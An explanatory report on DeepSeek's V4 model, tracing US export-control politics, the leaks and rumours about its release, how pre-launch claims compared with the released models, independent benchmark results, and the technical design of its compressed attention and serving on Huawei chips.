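Two people told Reuters in June that a committee of several government departments had approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other companies to the Entity List in 2025, but that the Commerce Department had never published the additions. This was before the official's claim in February, so the claim cannot have been the reason for the approval. According to Reuters' sources, Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce official in charge of export controls, had been avoiding new Chinese listings for fear of raising tensions with Beijing. Global Times' *US reportedly moves to hold off blacklisting DeepSeek* (2026) reported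 that China's foreign ministry responded by repeating its opposition to the Entity List.

The delay affected far more than DeepSeek. In June, CSIS's *Entity List Additions Cool to Their Slowest Pace Since 2008* (2026) found that the Commerce Department had added no one to the Entity List since October 2025. It also found that six of the seven export enforcement actions so far in 2026 stemmed from Entity List violations. Without listing DeepSeek, the government lacked the basis it had used in most of its recent cases, although shipping Blackwells to China without a licence was illegal regardless.

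The Pentagon keeps a separate list of Chinese military companies. Lawmakers pushed in 2025 for DeepSeek to be added, according to The Wire China, but it was apparently not among the 188 companies on the list the Pentagon published in June 2026.

Prosecutors did bring other chip-smuggling cases. In a joint statement on 16 November, the Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026) said seventeen defendants had been charged under the Trump administration, in six investigations involving billions of dollars' worth of chips. They also confirmed a criminal investigation of Megaspeed, which has links to the Shanghai data centre where Bloomberg found the Blackwells. The statement does not mention DeepSeek.

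The absence of a case against DeepSeek shows little, because the government might have lacked evidence it could use in court, wanted to protect its sources, or put trade talks first. There may also have been resistance inside the Commerce Department. In CBS News' *Lutnick, deputies impeded probes into Nvidia chip smuggling, insiders say* (2026), published on 3 December, insiders accused the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, and his deputies of obstructing chip-smuggling investigations. One source said cases had "died inside Commerce", and some of the department's investigators had turned to the FBI.

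## The launch expected in March and delivered in April

DeepSeek never announced a launch date for V4. The dates that circulated from January to April 2026 came from leaks and news reports, most of which cited unnamed people. Two of those dates passed before DeepSeek released V4 on 24 April.

### Mid-February and the first week of March

On 9 January, The Information reported that DeepSeek would release V4 in mid-February, around the Lunar New Year. It cited two people familiar with the company's internal affairs and warned that the schedule could change, according to the South Korean outlet Digital Today. Reuters could not immediately verify the story, as CGTN's *DeepSeek to launch coding-focused AI model, the Information reports* (2026) noted.

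The date was plausible at the time because DeepSeek had released R1 nine days before the 2025 Lunar New Year, and its employees had reportedly already compared V4 with Anthropic's and OpenAI's models on coding tasks. According to LabIndex's *DeepSeek Before V4* (2026), a summary of a Chinese feature article, DeepSeek also gave a small version of V4 to developers of open-source serving software around January so that they could adapt their programs. If so, this helps explain how the SGLang and vLLM teams had V4 running on Nvidia's chips on release day.

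The holiday passed on 17 February without a launch. Ten days later, the Financial Times reported that V4 would come out the following week. PYMNTS's *DeepSeek Poised to Unveil Latest AI Model* dates that report to 27 February and Taibo's *It is reported that DeepSeek will release a V4 multimodal model* (2026) dates it to 28 February, a difference probably caused by time zones. On Monday 2 March, TechNode was still reporting a launch "this week".

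That week passed without V4 too. The Financial Times' two sources were right that DeepSeek had been working with Huawei and Cambricon, so they probably knew something about the project. But the date they gave was about seven weeks too early, and they were wrong that V4 would generate pictures and video.

### The Two Sessions

Many readers took the March date as political because it coincided with the Two Sessions, which opened on 4 March 2026. These are the annual meetings of China's legislature, the National People's Congress, and its political advisory body, the Chinese People's Political Consultative Conference. The government uses them to present its economic goals for the year, and they dominate Chinese news while they last.

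A strong Chinese model adapted to Chinese chips would have suited the occasion. PYMNTS wrote that the launch was "timed ahead of" the meetings, and the Financial Times said this timing could further establish DeepSeek as a national AI champion. Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 tests China's AI ambitions against US rivals* attributed the same idea to analysts.

Neither retelling attributes the political motive to the two people who leaked the launch plan. PYMNTS cites them only for the plan to release V4, its multimodal features and the work with Chinese chipmakers, and TechNode's shorter summary of what the sources said does not mention the Two Sessions. The motive therefore looks like commentary by the newspaper or by analysts. It may have begun as a remark about timing, since any launch in the first days of March would have come just before or during the meetings.

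Nothing DeepSeek did in public supports the theory. It did not release V4 for the opening of the meetings, and did not mention them when it released the model in April. DeepSeek may still have aimed for the opening and missed it because the model or its Huawei software wasn't ready. But the April release was only a "preview", so the company could have put out a rougher one in March if the political date had mattered a great deal.

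### Signs that people took for V4

With no word from DeepSeek, people looked for signs of V4 in changes to its website and in unexplained models elsewhere. Evo (2026) wrote in *DeepSeek V4 Status Report*, a post on a community site for AI users, that DeepSeek had silently extended its models' context window to a million tokens on 11 February. V4 later had a window of that size, so the change may have been a test for it, but DeepSeek did not explain it.

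On 9 March, Chinese technology media reported that a "V4 Lite" had appeared on DeepSeek's website. TechBriefly (2026) repeated this as fact. A week later, the blog DeepSeek TechPulse (2026) marked the sighting as unconfirmed in *DeepSeek AI Latest Updates March 2026*. DeepSeek never released a model called V4 Lite. Users in March may have seen an early version of V4-Flash or another update to the old model.

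Two days after that sighting, an anonymous developer released a free model called Hunter Alpha on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models through one interface. The profile page listed a trillion parameters and a million-token context window, which matched what Chinese media expected of V4. When Reuters tested it, the chatbot described itself as Chinese and gave the same training data cutoff as DeepSeek's own chatbot, May 2025. It would not name its maker, according to *Mystery AI model suspected to be DeepSeek V4*, a Reuters story in The Standard.

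AlgeriaTech reports that users also examined how the model divided text into tokens, which resembled the practice of other Chinese models, and how quickly it replied, which suggested a mixture of experts. It adds that nobody guessed the right company. By 2026, several Chinese labs had models that fitted both clues.

On 18 March, Xiaomi, the Chinese maker of phones and electric cars, revealed that Hunter Alpha was an early test build of its MiMo-V2-Pro. *Hunter Alpha and Healer Alpha* (Chen, 2026) identifies a second anonymous model, Healer Alpha, which could also process images and sound, as Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Omni. Luo Fuli, who runs Xiaomi's model team, had previously worked at DeepSeek and said she had seen R1 being built.

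The mistake was understandable, but in February another anonymous OpenRouter model, Pony Alpha, had turned out to belong to a different Chinese company, Zhipu. Developers release models anonymously to get feedback from people who don't know who made them.

DeepSeek's chatbot then failed overnight on 29–30 March. Reports differ on how long the outage lasted: Baptista's *China's DeepSeek AI chatbot suffers longest outage since viral rise* (2026) gives 7 hours and 13 minutes, Caixin Global (2026) gives ten hours, and CnTechPost's *Chinese AI giant DeepSeek recovers from unexpected 12-hour crash* (2026) gives almost twelve. They differ largely because there were two faults. According to Outlook Business' *DeepSeek Outage Lasts Over Seven Hours, Raises Reliability Questions* (2026), DeepSeek acknowledged one at 9.35 pm and marked it as resolved about two hours later, then reported another that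 lasted until 10.33 am. Baptista's figure covers only the later fault. No earlier major outage of the web chatbot had lasted more than two hours.

DeepSeek gave no reason for the outage, and no published evidence connects it to V4. Baptista mentioned bugs from a software update as one common cause of such failures, so engineers may have been preparing for V4, but heavy demand is at least as good an explanation. Caixin Global reported that AI use surged across China that month, and that Zhipu and Alibaba Cloud raised the prices of their coding subscriptions or sold out of them. MiniMax, another Chinese developer, had begun to limit use of its new model at peak hours.

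The strongest sign of the coming launch appeared on 8 April, when DeepSeek's website began offering a choice between "Quick Mode" and "Expert Mode". CnTechPost's *Chinese AI star DeepSeek targets late Apr for V4 model release* reported widespread speculation that Expert Mode was running a lightweight test version of V4. In its release announcement, DeepSeek (2026) told users to try V4 through "Expert Mode / Instant Mode", so the new menu did eventually give access to V4. It is unknown whether any version of V4 was already running there on 8 April.

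### The April forecasts

Forecasts of an April launch had begun by mid-March. TechBriefly relayed one from an outfit called Whale Lab, which also suggested that the two anonymous OpenRouter models could be early versions of V4. V4 did launch in April, but those models were not early versions of it. The feature that LabIndex summarised also called April a likely date and mid-February an optimistic one.

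On 3 April, The Information (2026) wrote that V4 would probably appear "in the next few weeks". This forecast was more cautious than its January one and, unlike that one, proved correct. By then the press was also covering the delay itself, and around 9 April an article from the news agency AFP, carried by The Standard (2026), described V4 as "nowhere in sight".

The next day, according to CnTechPost, the Chinese outlet Chuangzhiji reported that Liang Wenfeng had told staff V4 would launch in late April. Unlike the earlier leaks, this one named the person who would decide the launch date. It was the most precise forecast, and it proved correct.

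On Sunday 19 April, Yifan Zhang, an AI researcher at Princeton University who had worked at ByteDance, posted "V4, next week." on X. CnTechPost's *DeepSeek V4 launch expected this week following researcher's tweet* (2026) called Zhang an industry insider but did not explain how a Princeton researcher would know the launch date. DeepSeek did not respond to questions about the date.

DeepSeek released V4 that Friday, more than two months after the Lunar New Year date some analysts had expected, as AP's *China's DeepSeek rolls out a long-anticipated update of its AI model* noted. DeepSeek did not explain the timing in its announcement, but it asked readers to rely only on its official accounts for company news, "amid recent attention".

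### Why V4 took until April

V4 was released sixteen months after V3 and nine weeks after the Lunar New Year. Most explanations for its lateness don't distinguish between these two waits, although the evidence for each is different.

Zhou Xinyu of 36Kr, a Beijing technology news outlet, gives the fullest account of the long wait, in passages translated in ChinaTalk's *DeepSeek V4*. Zhou attributes V4's lateness partly to moving the training framework, the software that coordinates training across many chips, from Nvidia's chips to Huawei's Ascend. Zhou also mentions changes in how DeepSeek made decisions and a serious training failure in mid-2025. The Financial Times had separately reported DeepSeek's trouble with training on Huawei's chips in 2025.

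The word "migrating" may still mislead, because the available evidence suggests that DeepSeek trained V4 mainly on Nvidia chips. Months after the release, Liang told investors that he expected Huawei to start delivering training chips to DeepSeek in the fourth quarter of 2026 at the earliest, according to The Information's *DeepSeek Bets Big on Huawei Chips to Bypass U.S. Export Controls*. Most likely DeepSeek tried to move its training to Ascend, ran into trouble and did most of the work on Nvidia hardware. An abandoned attempt could have delayed the model by as many months as a successful one.

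The evidence for internal disagreement is thinner. One unnamed insider told 36Kr that opinions on the direction of training were "not entirely unified" and that staff found it hard to reconcile Liang's demands with the practical work. Such a dispute could matter a great deal at DeepSeek, which according to LabIndex had no second-in-command and only two levels in its research team, Liang and everyone else. But the insider was describing the period when DeepSeek was readapting to new chips, and did not estimate how long the disagreement delayed the model.

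Neither the failed training nor the dispute explains why V4 slipped from February to April. By January, DeepSeek's employees had a model good enough to test against American rivals, and outside developers reportedly had a small version. DeepSeek may still have been refining the larger model, but its problems of mid-2025 were long over.

Preparing the software for Chinese chips fits those nine weeks better, because the code rewriting reported by The Information, and relayed by Reuters, took place in the few months before early April. After the release, Yuyuantantian, a social media account affiliated with China's state broadcaster, also linked the delay to deeper integration with Chinese chips, according to Bloomberg's *DeepSeek V4 delay shows shift to China chips, says CCTV account*. This is weak evidence, because the account had an obvious interest in presenting a late product as a strategic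 choice. The Information's report is stronger because it appeared before the launch and described the work itself, although its sources did not say that this work had delayed the release.

Wei Sun, an analyst at Counterpoint Research, gave AFP a similar explanation, saying that moving to domestic chips required "substantial re-engineering" and could slow development. Stephen Wu, the founder of the investment fund Carthage Capital, blamed the lack of unrestricted access to Nvidia's best hardware. AFP did not report that either had information from DeepSeek.

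DeepSeek lacked computing power, as its launch-day warning about V4-Pro's throughput showed. In April it was planning a large data centre in Ulanqab, Inner Mongolia, according to CnTechPost. In July, Liang told investors that China trailed the United States in AI mainly because it lacked computing resources, not talent, according to TechNews' *DeepSeek 創辦人梁文鋒放話華為一年就可擺脫輝達，美中差距只在算力* (2026). He was raising money to pay for computing power, which gave him a reason to stress the shortage. However, his comments became public through a leak, and *DeepSeek pauses fundraising after founder's leaked comments go viral* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that DeepSeek then suspended the funding round.

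The shortage probably slowed V4's training and the experiments that preceded it. It explains the last nine weeks less well, because DeepSeek launched V4 with limited service while the shortage continued.

DeepSeek also lost some important researchers. LabIndex names Wang Bingxuan, a core author of the company's first language model, whom Tencent hired in late 2025, and Guo Daya, a core author of R1, who left in early 2026. Wei Haoran, who led work on reading text from images, left around the Lunar New Year. KrASIA, in *DeepSeek V4 report lists ten departures*, counted at least five key departures since mid-2025.

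The same item suggests that the departures were limited. V4's technical report lists nearly 300 contributors, of whom ten, or about 3%, left after working on the model. LabIndex also found no case of a whole group leaving. Losing a core author can hurt a project more than the percentage suggests, but no source identifies a part of V4 that was delayed by a departure.

Some of the nine-week delay may reflect early press reports rather than a missed deadline at DeepSeek. According to LabIndex, DeepSeek's staff worked without explicit deadlines and mostly went home between six and seven in the evening. The "mid-February" date may therefore have been a hope that someone passed on to a reporter, and DeepSeek would have had little reason to hurry just because newspapers had printed it.

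## V4 as reported and V4 as released

DeepSeek released V4 as two models, neither of which was the size that most articles had predicted. V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters, with 49 billion active for any one token, and V4-Flash has 284 billion, with 13 billion active. Both have a context window of a million tokens and accept and produce only text. According to *DeepSeek-V4*, the company's technical report, V4-Pro was pre-trained on 33 trillion tokens and V4-Flash on 32 trillion, more than twice as many as V3. DeepSeek published the weights of both models under the MIT licence.

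V4-Pro's files take up 865 gigabytes and V4-Flash's take up 160, according to the software blogger Simon Willison's *DeepSeek V4—almost on the frontier, a fraction of the price* (2026). Willison thought V4-Pro was the largest open-weight model yet, larger than the Chinese lab Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6, which has 1.1 trillion parameters.

| Claim before the launch | First known source | What DeepSeek released | Correct? |
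|---|---|---|---|
| Better at coding than Claude and GPT | The Information, 9 January, citing two people | Strong at coding, but behind the best American models | Partly |
| Generates images and video | Financial Times, 27 February, citing two people | Text only | No |
| About a trillion parameters | No known source; in circulation before mid-February | 1.6 trillion and 284 billion | No |
| Million-token context | DeepSeek's own app, 11 February | A million tokens | Yes |
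| 83.7% on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test | A deleted Reddit post and a post on X | 80.6% in DeepSeek's own test | No |
| A memory system called Engram | Guesswork from a DeepSeek paper published in January | Left for future work | No |
| Open weights | No known source; DeepSeek's usual practice | Open weights, MIT licence | Yes |

### Images and video

The Financial Times made the biggest mistake among the well-sourced reports. Its two sources said V4 would generate pictures and video as well as text, and outlets such as PYMNTS and TechNode repeated the claim. The released model takes in and produces only text, as V3.2 did, according to *DeepSeek is back among the leading open weights models with V4 Pro* (2026) by Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models independently.

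36Kr reported, in a passage translated by ChinaTalk, that DeepSeek had postponed training for multimodal generation, mainly because it lacked computing power and cash. If so, DeepSeek did intend to build the feature, and the Financial Times' sources may have described a real plan that the company had dropped. 36Kr did not say when DeepSeek made the decision, but the Financial Times published its story only eight weeks before V4's release, so its sources' information was probably already out of date.

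DeepSeek's shortage of computing power is well documented, but its shortage of cash is less certain. Fortune (2026) wrote that DeepSeek was not short of money, because the hedge fund High-Flyer owned it, and cited the Financial Times' explanation that DeepSeek was seeking investors in order to keep its researchers. 36Kr's insiders also mentioned staff, but added that DeepSeek needed money to train larger models. Both accounts could be true if High-Flyer could cover DeepSeek's current bills but not a much bigger training run. Departures may also have played a part, as the Shanghai news site The Paper listed multimodality among the areas in which DeepSeek had lost core researchers.

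DeepSeek said in the technical report that it was working on multimodal capabilities. On 21 August it released V4 Flash Vision Exp, a multimodal model built on V4-Flash, to paying developers, according to SiliconANGLE's *DeepSeek debuts multimodal language model competitive with Opus 4.8* (2026). The name suggests that the model reads images, a much smaller step than generating video.

### A trillion parameters and a million tokens

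Introl's *DeepSeek V4's 1-Trillion Parameter Architecture Targets Western AI Coding Dominance*, a technology vendor's blog post from before mid-February, is the earliest known article to give V4 a trillion parameters, and it presented the number as fact. By 11 April, Gizchina's *DeepSeek V4 Expected to Launch in Late April with Massive Parameter Scale* (2026) had also given a figure for active parameters, 32 to 37 billion. V3 has 37 billion, so this looks like a guess based on the old model. The released V4-Pro has 60% more total parameters than rumoured and at least 12 billion more active ones. A trillion was an easy guess because Moonshot's Kimi models had already reached that size.

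Introl also wrote that V4 would run on two RTX 4090s, Nvidia gaming cards with 24 gigabytes of memory each. V4-Flash's weights would need more than three times the two cards' combined memory, and V4-Pro's would need eighteen times that memory.

The million-token window had much better evidence behind it. Three days after DeepSeek extended the window in its app and on its website on 11 February, it announced a "long-text model test", according to the marketing agency Digital Applied. Users could check the change themselves by pasting in a long document. Gizchina was still calling the window a strong rumour two months later, which was more caution than the claim needed. At the launch DeepSeek made a million tokens the default on all its services, having redesigned V4's attention to make such long texts affordable. (In Muller (2026), *China's DeepSeek launches preview of new AI model*, DeepSeek's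 statement appears as "one million words". A million tokens of English is fewer words than that.)

V4 can accept a million tokens, but it handles texts that long less reliably than shorter ones. DeepSeek measured this with MRCR, a test in which a model must find particular passages in a long text. V4's results were stable up to 128,000 tokens and then declined. At a million tokens, V4-Pro scored 83.5, between Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro at 76.3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 at 92.9.

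Some commentators tried to work out V4's design from DeepSeek's research papers, with mixed results. In late February the coding-tool company Kilo Code published *DeepSeek V4: Rumors vs Reality for the Next Big Coding Model*, which marked three rumours as true or likely. One was that V4 would use Engram, a method from a January paper that reduces the GPU's work by keeping fixed knowledge in ordinary computer memory. V4 did not use it, and DeepSeek's technical report cites the Engram paper as an example of what the company will explore next. Commentators did correctly predict sparse attention and "manifold-constrained hyper-connections", a way of carrying information between a model's layers that keeps training stable.

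No article seems to have had a source for predicting open weights either. remio's *DeepSeek V4 Is Coming* named the wrong licence, Apache 2.0, which is about as permissive as the actual one, MIT. The prediction was reasonable because DeepSeek had released its earlier main models with open weights, though it was not certain. According to ChinaTalk, other Chinese labs had recently been moving away from open releases.

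### The leaked benchmark score

SWE-bench Verified tests whether a model can fix real bugs in open-source software. In February a screenshot on X gave V4 a score of 83.7%, ahead of Claude Opus 4.5 at 80.9% and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 at 80.0%. Kilo Code traced the number to a deleted Reddit post and a single account on X.

The screenshot was almost certainly fake. *DeepSeek V4 Benchmark Leak Fuels Talk of a New Coding King*, published by AI Insight Log, gives two reasons. The first is that the image also showed a score of 99.4% on AIME, an American school mathematics contest. Sceptics argued that this was impossible because the two highest possible scores are 119 out of 120 (99.2%) and 120 out of 120. This argument is weaker than it looks, because it assumes that the model tried each of the year's thirty problems four times. If it tried each one sixteen times, 477 correct answers out of 480 would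 give 99.4%.

The second, much better reason is that the image also included a score on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a restricted set of mathematics problems run by the research group Epoch AI. Epoch's director, Jaime Sevilla, said V4 had not been evaluated on it.

On 16 March, Gülen (2026) still repeated the number in *DeepSeek V4 and Tencent's new Hunyuan model to launch in April*, attributing it to "internal leaks". Gülen also wrote that V4 might surpass "Claude 3.5", a model from 2024.

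DeepSeek's own figure for V4-Pro, published in April, was 80.6%. The fake was only three points off, but anyone inventing a score for a strong new model would have picked something in the low eighties, because the leading models were all close together on this test. DeepSeek's comparison gives 80.8% for Claude Opus 4.6, 80.6% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 80.2% for Kimi K2.6.

### How good V4 was in April 2026

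DeepSeek compared V4-Pro, at its highest reasoning effort, with Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. V4-Pro did best in competitive programming, with a rating of 3,206 on Codeforces problems against 3,168 for GPT-5.4. DeepSeek said that rating would rank 23rd among human contestants. On SimpleQA-Verified, a test of factual knowledge, V4-Pro scored 57.9%, well above Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 but far below Gemini's 75.6%. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, it came last of the four with 37.7%.

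V4-Pro needs to reason at length to get such results. On the February 2026 HMMT, a mathematics contest, it scored 31.7% when it answered directly and 95.2% at maximum reasoning effort.

DeepSeek estimated that V4 trailed the best models by about three to six months. It based this on reasoning tests, where V4-Pro scored slightly below GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

The technical report also gives a way to check The Information's January claim, which was based on DeepSeek staff's tests on internal benchmarks. DeepSeek's engineers supplied about 200 coding tasks from their own work, and the company kept 30 of them as a test. V4-Pro passed 67%, compared with 47% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 70% for Claude Opus 4.5, which passed just one more task than V4-Pro. Opus 4.5 was already available in January, so V4 did not beat the best Claude model of the time on this test. The staff may have used a different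 benchmark in January, or compared V4 with Sonnet.

In a survey of 85 DeepSeek developers and researchers, 52% said V4-Pro was ready to be their main coding model, and another 39% leaned toward yes. The respondents had reason to favor their own company's model, but they still complained of trivial mistakes, misread instructions and overthinking.

The other coding claim from January, which CGTN relayed, was that V4 had made a breakthrough with extremely long coding prompts. A Chinese programming blogger quoted by ChinaTalk gives this some support. The blogger tried V4 on four software projects and found that it kept track of details across long code, which other Chinese models struggled to do. But the blogger also found that V4-Pro sometimes forgot parts of a large task until reminded.

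### Independent tests

CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested V4-Pro in April and published its results on 1 May. It called V4-Pro the most capable Chinese model it had evaluated but judged it about eight months behind the leading American models, with capabilities close to those of OpenAI's GPT-5.

CAISI reached that estimate with a method from educational testing. It gives each AI model an ability, θ, and each task a difficulty, δ. The model's chance of solving the task is σ(θ − δ), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x). A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty has a 50% chance of solving it. CAISI finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results, giving equal weight to cybersecurity, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics.

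V4-Pro scored 800 on CAISI's scale, Opus 4.6 scored 999 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. Each extra 200 points triples the odds of solving a given task, so GPT-5.5's odds were about twelve times V4-Pro's. GPT-5.4 mini, one of OpenAI's smaller models, scored 749, and its margin of error overlaps with V4-Pro's.

The table below compares CAISI's scores with DeepSeek's, which date from 24 April. The two used different OpenAI models.

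| Test | Tester | V4-Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 | OpenAI model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | DeepSeek | 90.1% | 91.3% | 93.0% (GPT-5.4) |
| GPQA Diamond | CAISI | 90% | 91% | 96% (GPT-5.5) |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing bugs) | DeepSeek | 80.6% | 80.8% | none given |
| SWE-bench Verified | CAISI | 74% | 79% | 81% (GPT-5.5) |
| PortBench (rewriting programs in another language) | CAISI | 44% | 60% | 78% (GPT-5.5) |
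| ARC-AGI-2, semi-private (abstract puzzles) | CAISI | 46% | 63% | 79% (GPT-5.5) |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking challenges) | CAISI | 32% | 46% | 71% (GPT-5.5) |

DeepSeek and CAISI agree on GPQA Diamond, which CAISI used to check that it was running V4 properly. On SWE-bench Verified, CAISI's score for V4-Pro was almost seven points lower than DeepSeek's, while the gap for Opus 4.6 was only about two points. CAISI says its scores on this test tend to be lower than other people's, partly because it limits how many tokens a model may use. That limit may have hurt V4-Pro more, since V4-Pro was one of the wordiest models Artificial Analysis had tested, producing 190 million tokens across its evaluations.

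Most of the disagreement comes from tests that DeepSeek did not report. V4-Pro was 14 to 17 points behind Opus 4.6 on PortBench, ARC-AGI-2 and the hacking challenges. PortBench and this version of ARC-AGI-2 are not public, so their questions are unlikely to be in a model's training data. The scores could mean that V4 benefited from seeing material like the public tests during training, or that it is worse at unfamiliar kinds of work.

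CAISI's estimate has weaknesses too. CAISI is part of a government that was competing with China over AI, and outsiders cannot rerun PortBench. Hacking makes up a fifth of the total score, while Chinese writing, one of V4's strengths, is not included. But CAISI chose its tests before seeing the results, and the non-public ones are harder to game, so its estimate is probably the better guide to how V4 would do on new work.

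CAISI's estimate of eight months is only two months above the upper end of DeepSeek's own range of three to six months. That range was more modest than DeepSeek's table of scores, which by CAISI's reading put V4 level with models about two months old. DeepSeek had compared V4 with GPT-5.4, but OpenAI released the more advanced GPT-5.5 during launch week, as Fortune noted. ChinaTalk also thought the gap felt wider than DeepSeek's range, though it had no measurement of its own. CAISI found that Chinese models generally trail American ones by roughly eight months, so on its figures V4 left the gap about the same.

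Artificial Analysis published its results for V4 on 24 April. V4-Pro scored 52 on the Intelligence Index, which combines several tests, up from 42 for V3.2. V4-Flash scored 47. Among open-weight reasoning models, V4-Pro ranked second on the index, behind Kimi K2.6 at 54, and first on GDPval-AA, a test of practical office work.

This ranking and DeepSeek's own table of scores both fit badly with the company's launch announcement, which claimed the best results of any open model in "Agentic Coding benchmarks". On SWE-bench Pro, a harder coding test, Kimi K2.6 scored 58.6% and V4-Pro 55.4%. Kimi was also slightly ahead on a multilingual version, while V4-Pro narrowly won on two other coding tests. DeepSeek more accurately called the models comparable in its technical report.

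Artificial Analysis' most worrying result was that when V4-Pro did not know the answer to a factual question, it answered anyway 94% of the time. V4-Flash did so 96% of the time. The Chinese blogger had praised V4 for hallucinating little, but had tested whether it stayed faithful to code it was given, not whether it admitted ignorance.

All these scores describe V4 in spring 2026. Artificial Analysis has since changed its index, so V4-Pro's original score of 52 is not comparable with later results. *DeepSeek V4 Flash 0420 vs DeepSeek V4 Pro 0424* now gives the same model 45. By 31 July, an updated V4-Flash was six points ahead of V4-Pro, according to Artificial Analysis (2026). In September, DeepSeek (2026) announced that it was phasing out the April V4-Pro because its smaller V4.1-Flash was better, and by late 2026 V4-Pro was far behind the frontier.

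### Which early claims were reliable

Reports about V4 were more reliable when they described something that already existed. DeepSeek's staff had run coding tests by January, its engineers were working with Huawei and Cambricon by February, and the million-token window was in the app. Reports of these things were broadly right, although the coding claim overstated V4's performance. Image and video generation and the early launch dates were plans at best, and DeepSeek could have changed them even if the sources described them accurately. The number of sources does not explain which claims held up, because The Information and the Financial Times each relied on two unnamed people.

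Precise numbers without a source were the least reliable. The trillion parameters and the 83.7% score gained credibility as more sites repeated them, but those sites added no evidence. Predictions based on DeepSeek's usual practice were more accurate. A guess that V4 would be another text-only model with open weights, like V3.2, would have been more accurate than the Financial Times on modality and remio on the licence.

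## How V4 was adapted to Huawei's Ascend chips

V4 is hard to serve for two reasons. Its million-token context window produces a large KV cache, the stored record of earlier tokens. V4-Pro's 1.6 trillion parameters also fill the memory of many chips, which must then exchange data constantly. DeepSeek designed the model to ease both problems. Its engineers and Huawei's also had to write new software because Ascend chips cannot run Nvidia code.

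### Attention over merged tokens

The KV cache stores a key and a value for each earlier token. The model uses the key to calculate how relevant the token is, and the value contains the information it takes from that token. In a standard design, every token adds an entry in every layer, and the model compares each new token with all earlier tokens.

DeepSeek's V3 models made each entry smaller but still kept one per token. V4 also keeps fewer entries, as the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka explains. It has two kinds of attention layer, which merge tokens to different degrees.

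The first kind uses Compressed Sparse Attention (CSA), which merges every m = 4 tokens into one entry. In slightly simplified notation, *DeepSeek-V4*, the company's technical report, defines entry i as

entryᵢ = Σ aⱼ ⊙ xⱼ (over the four tokens of group i) + Σ bⱼ ⊙ yⱼ (over the four tokens of group i − 1)

Here xⱼ and yⱼ are two lists of 512 numbers that the layer computes for token j, aⱼ and bⱼ are weights, and ⊙ multiplies lists number by number. For each of the 512 positions, the eight weights are positive and add up to one, so an entry can take one feature mainly from one token and another feature from its neighbour. Each entry draws on eight tokens to avoid losing information at the edge of a group. A new entry starts only every four tokens, so the cache still shrinks to a quarter of its length.

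The indexer, which DeepSeek introduced with V3.2-Exp, then selects among the merged entries. It gives each entry s a score for the current token t:

score(t, s) = Σ wₕ · max(0, qₕ · Kₛ)

Kₛ is a short key of 128 numbers for the entry. The model computes 64 queries qₕ, each with a weight wₕ, from the current token, and the sum runs over all 64. Each query can measure a different kind of relevance. The layer then uses only the k entries with the highest scores, where k is 1,024 in V4-Pro and 512 in V4-Flash.

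The second kind of layer uses Heavily Compressed Attention (HCA), which merges each non-overlapping group of m′ = 128 tokens into one entry. This leaves so few entries that the layer can attend to all of them without an indexer.

A model must not use information from later tokens, so a token cannot read the merged entry for its own group, which covers the most recent text. In an HCA layer, this would leave the first 127 tokens of a text with nothing to read. Both kinds of layer therefore also keep the last 128 tokens unmerged.

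### A worked example at one million tokens

V4-Pro has 61 attention layers. The first two use HCA and the others alternate, which makes 30 CSA layers and 31 HCA layers. For a text of 1,048,576 tokens (2²⁰, the usual meaning of "a million" in this context), the numbers are:

| | CSA layer | HCA layer |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens per merged entry | 4 | 128 |
| Merged entries in the cache | 262,144 | 8,192 |
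| Merged entries read for each new token | 1,024 | 8,192 |
| Recent tokens read unmerged | 128 | 128 |
| Cache size per layer, at 16 bits per number | 320 MiB | 8 MiB |

A standard layer would read more than a million entries for each new token. The CSA layer reads one in 256 of its 262,144 merged entries, but its indexer first has to score all of them, so DeepSeek gave the indexer short keys and a four-bit number format. The indexer's keys take up 64 of the 320 MiB in each CSA layer.

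V4's cache takes up 9.62 GiB over all 61 layers, with about 97% of it in the CSA layers. The vLLM team calculated the same total and compared it with 83.9 GiB, 8.7 times as much, for a V3.2-style model with as many layers. Storing most of V4's cache at eight bits per value and the indexer's part at four roughly halves its size.

DeepSeek reports that at a million tokens, V4-Pro needs 27% of V3.2's computation per token and 10% of its cache, while V4-Flash needs 10% and 7%. vLLM's count works out to 11.5% of the cache for V4-Pro, probably because vLLM used 16-bit values for both models, while DeepSeek's figure includes the savings from shorter number formats.

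These savings are smaller for shorter texts. For a short question, attention is a small part of the work, and V4-Pro probably needs more computation than V3.2 because it has 49 billion active parameters instead of 37 billion.

A small cache is particularly useful on the Ascend 950PR, the version of Huawei's new chip for prefill, the stage when the model reads the prompt. The 950PR has 128 GB of memory, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei Ascend NPU roadmap examined*. At 16 bits, the V3.2-style cache for a single million-token conversation would fill about 70% of that memory, while V4's fills 8%. The chip also reads its memory at only 1.6 terabytes a second, half the speed of the older 910C and a fifth that of Nvidia's B200.

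This design makes the serving software more complicated. Serving programs usually divide the cache into blocks of one kind, but V4 has several kinds of entry, along with leftover tokens that can't be merged until their group is full. DeepSeek keeps the leftover and recent tokens in a small, fixed-size area for each conversation. It puts the merged entries in blocks that cover a multiple of 128 tokens, so that each block holds only whole entries, whether they merge 4 tokens (CSA) or 128 (HCA). vLLM uses blocks of 256 tokens, which hold 64 entries in a CSA layer and two in an HCA layer.

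DeepSeek also saves caches to disk so that V4 doesn't have to process a long document again when several requests begin with it. The merged entries are small enough to save in full. The unmerged entries would take about eight times as much space, because every token has one in every layer. DeepSeek can save all of them, save them at intervals, or save none and recompute the last stretch when needed. In V4-Pro, that stretch is 128 × 61 = 7,808 tokens.

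### Hiding communication behind computation

Each of V4-Pro's layers has 384 experts, plus one that every token uses. The router chooses six of the 384 for each token, compared with eight of 256 in V3. The experts hold more than 95% of the model's parameters, so they have to be spread across many chips. V3 limited how many machines each token's chosen experts could be on. DeepSeek dropped that limit in V4, which makes good communication between machines more important.

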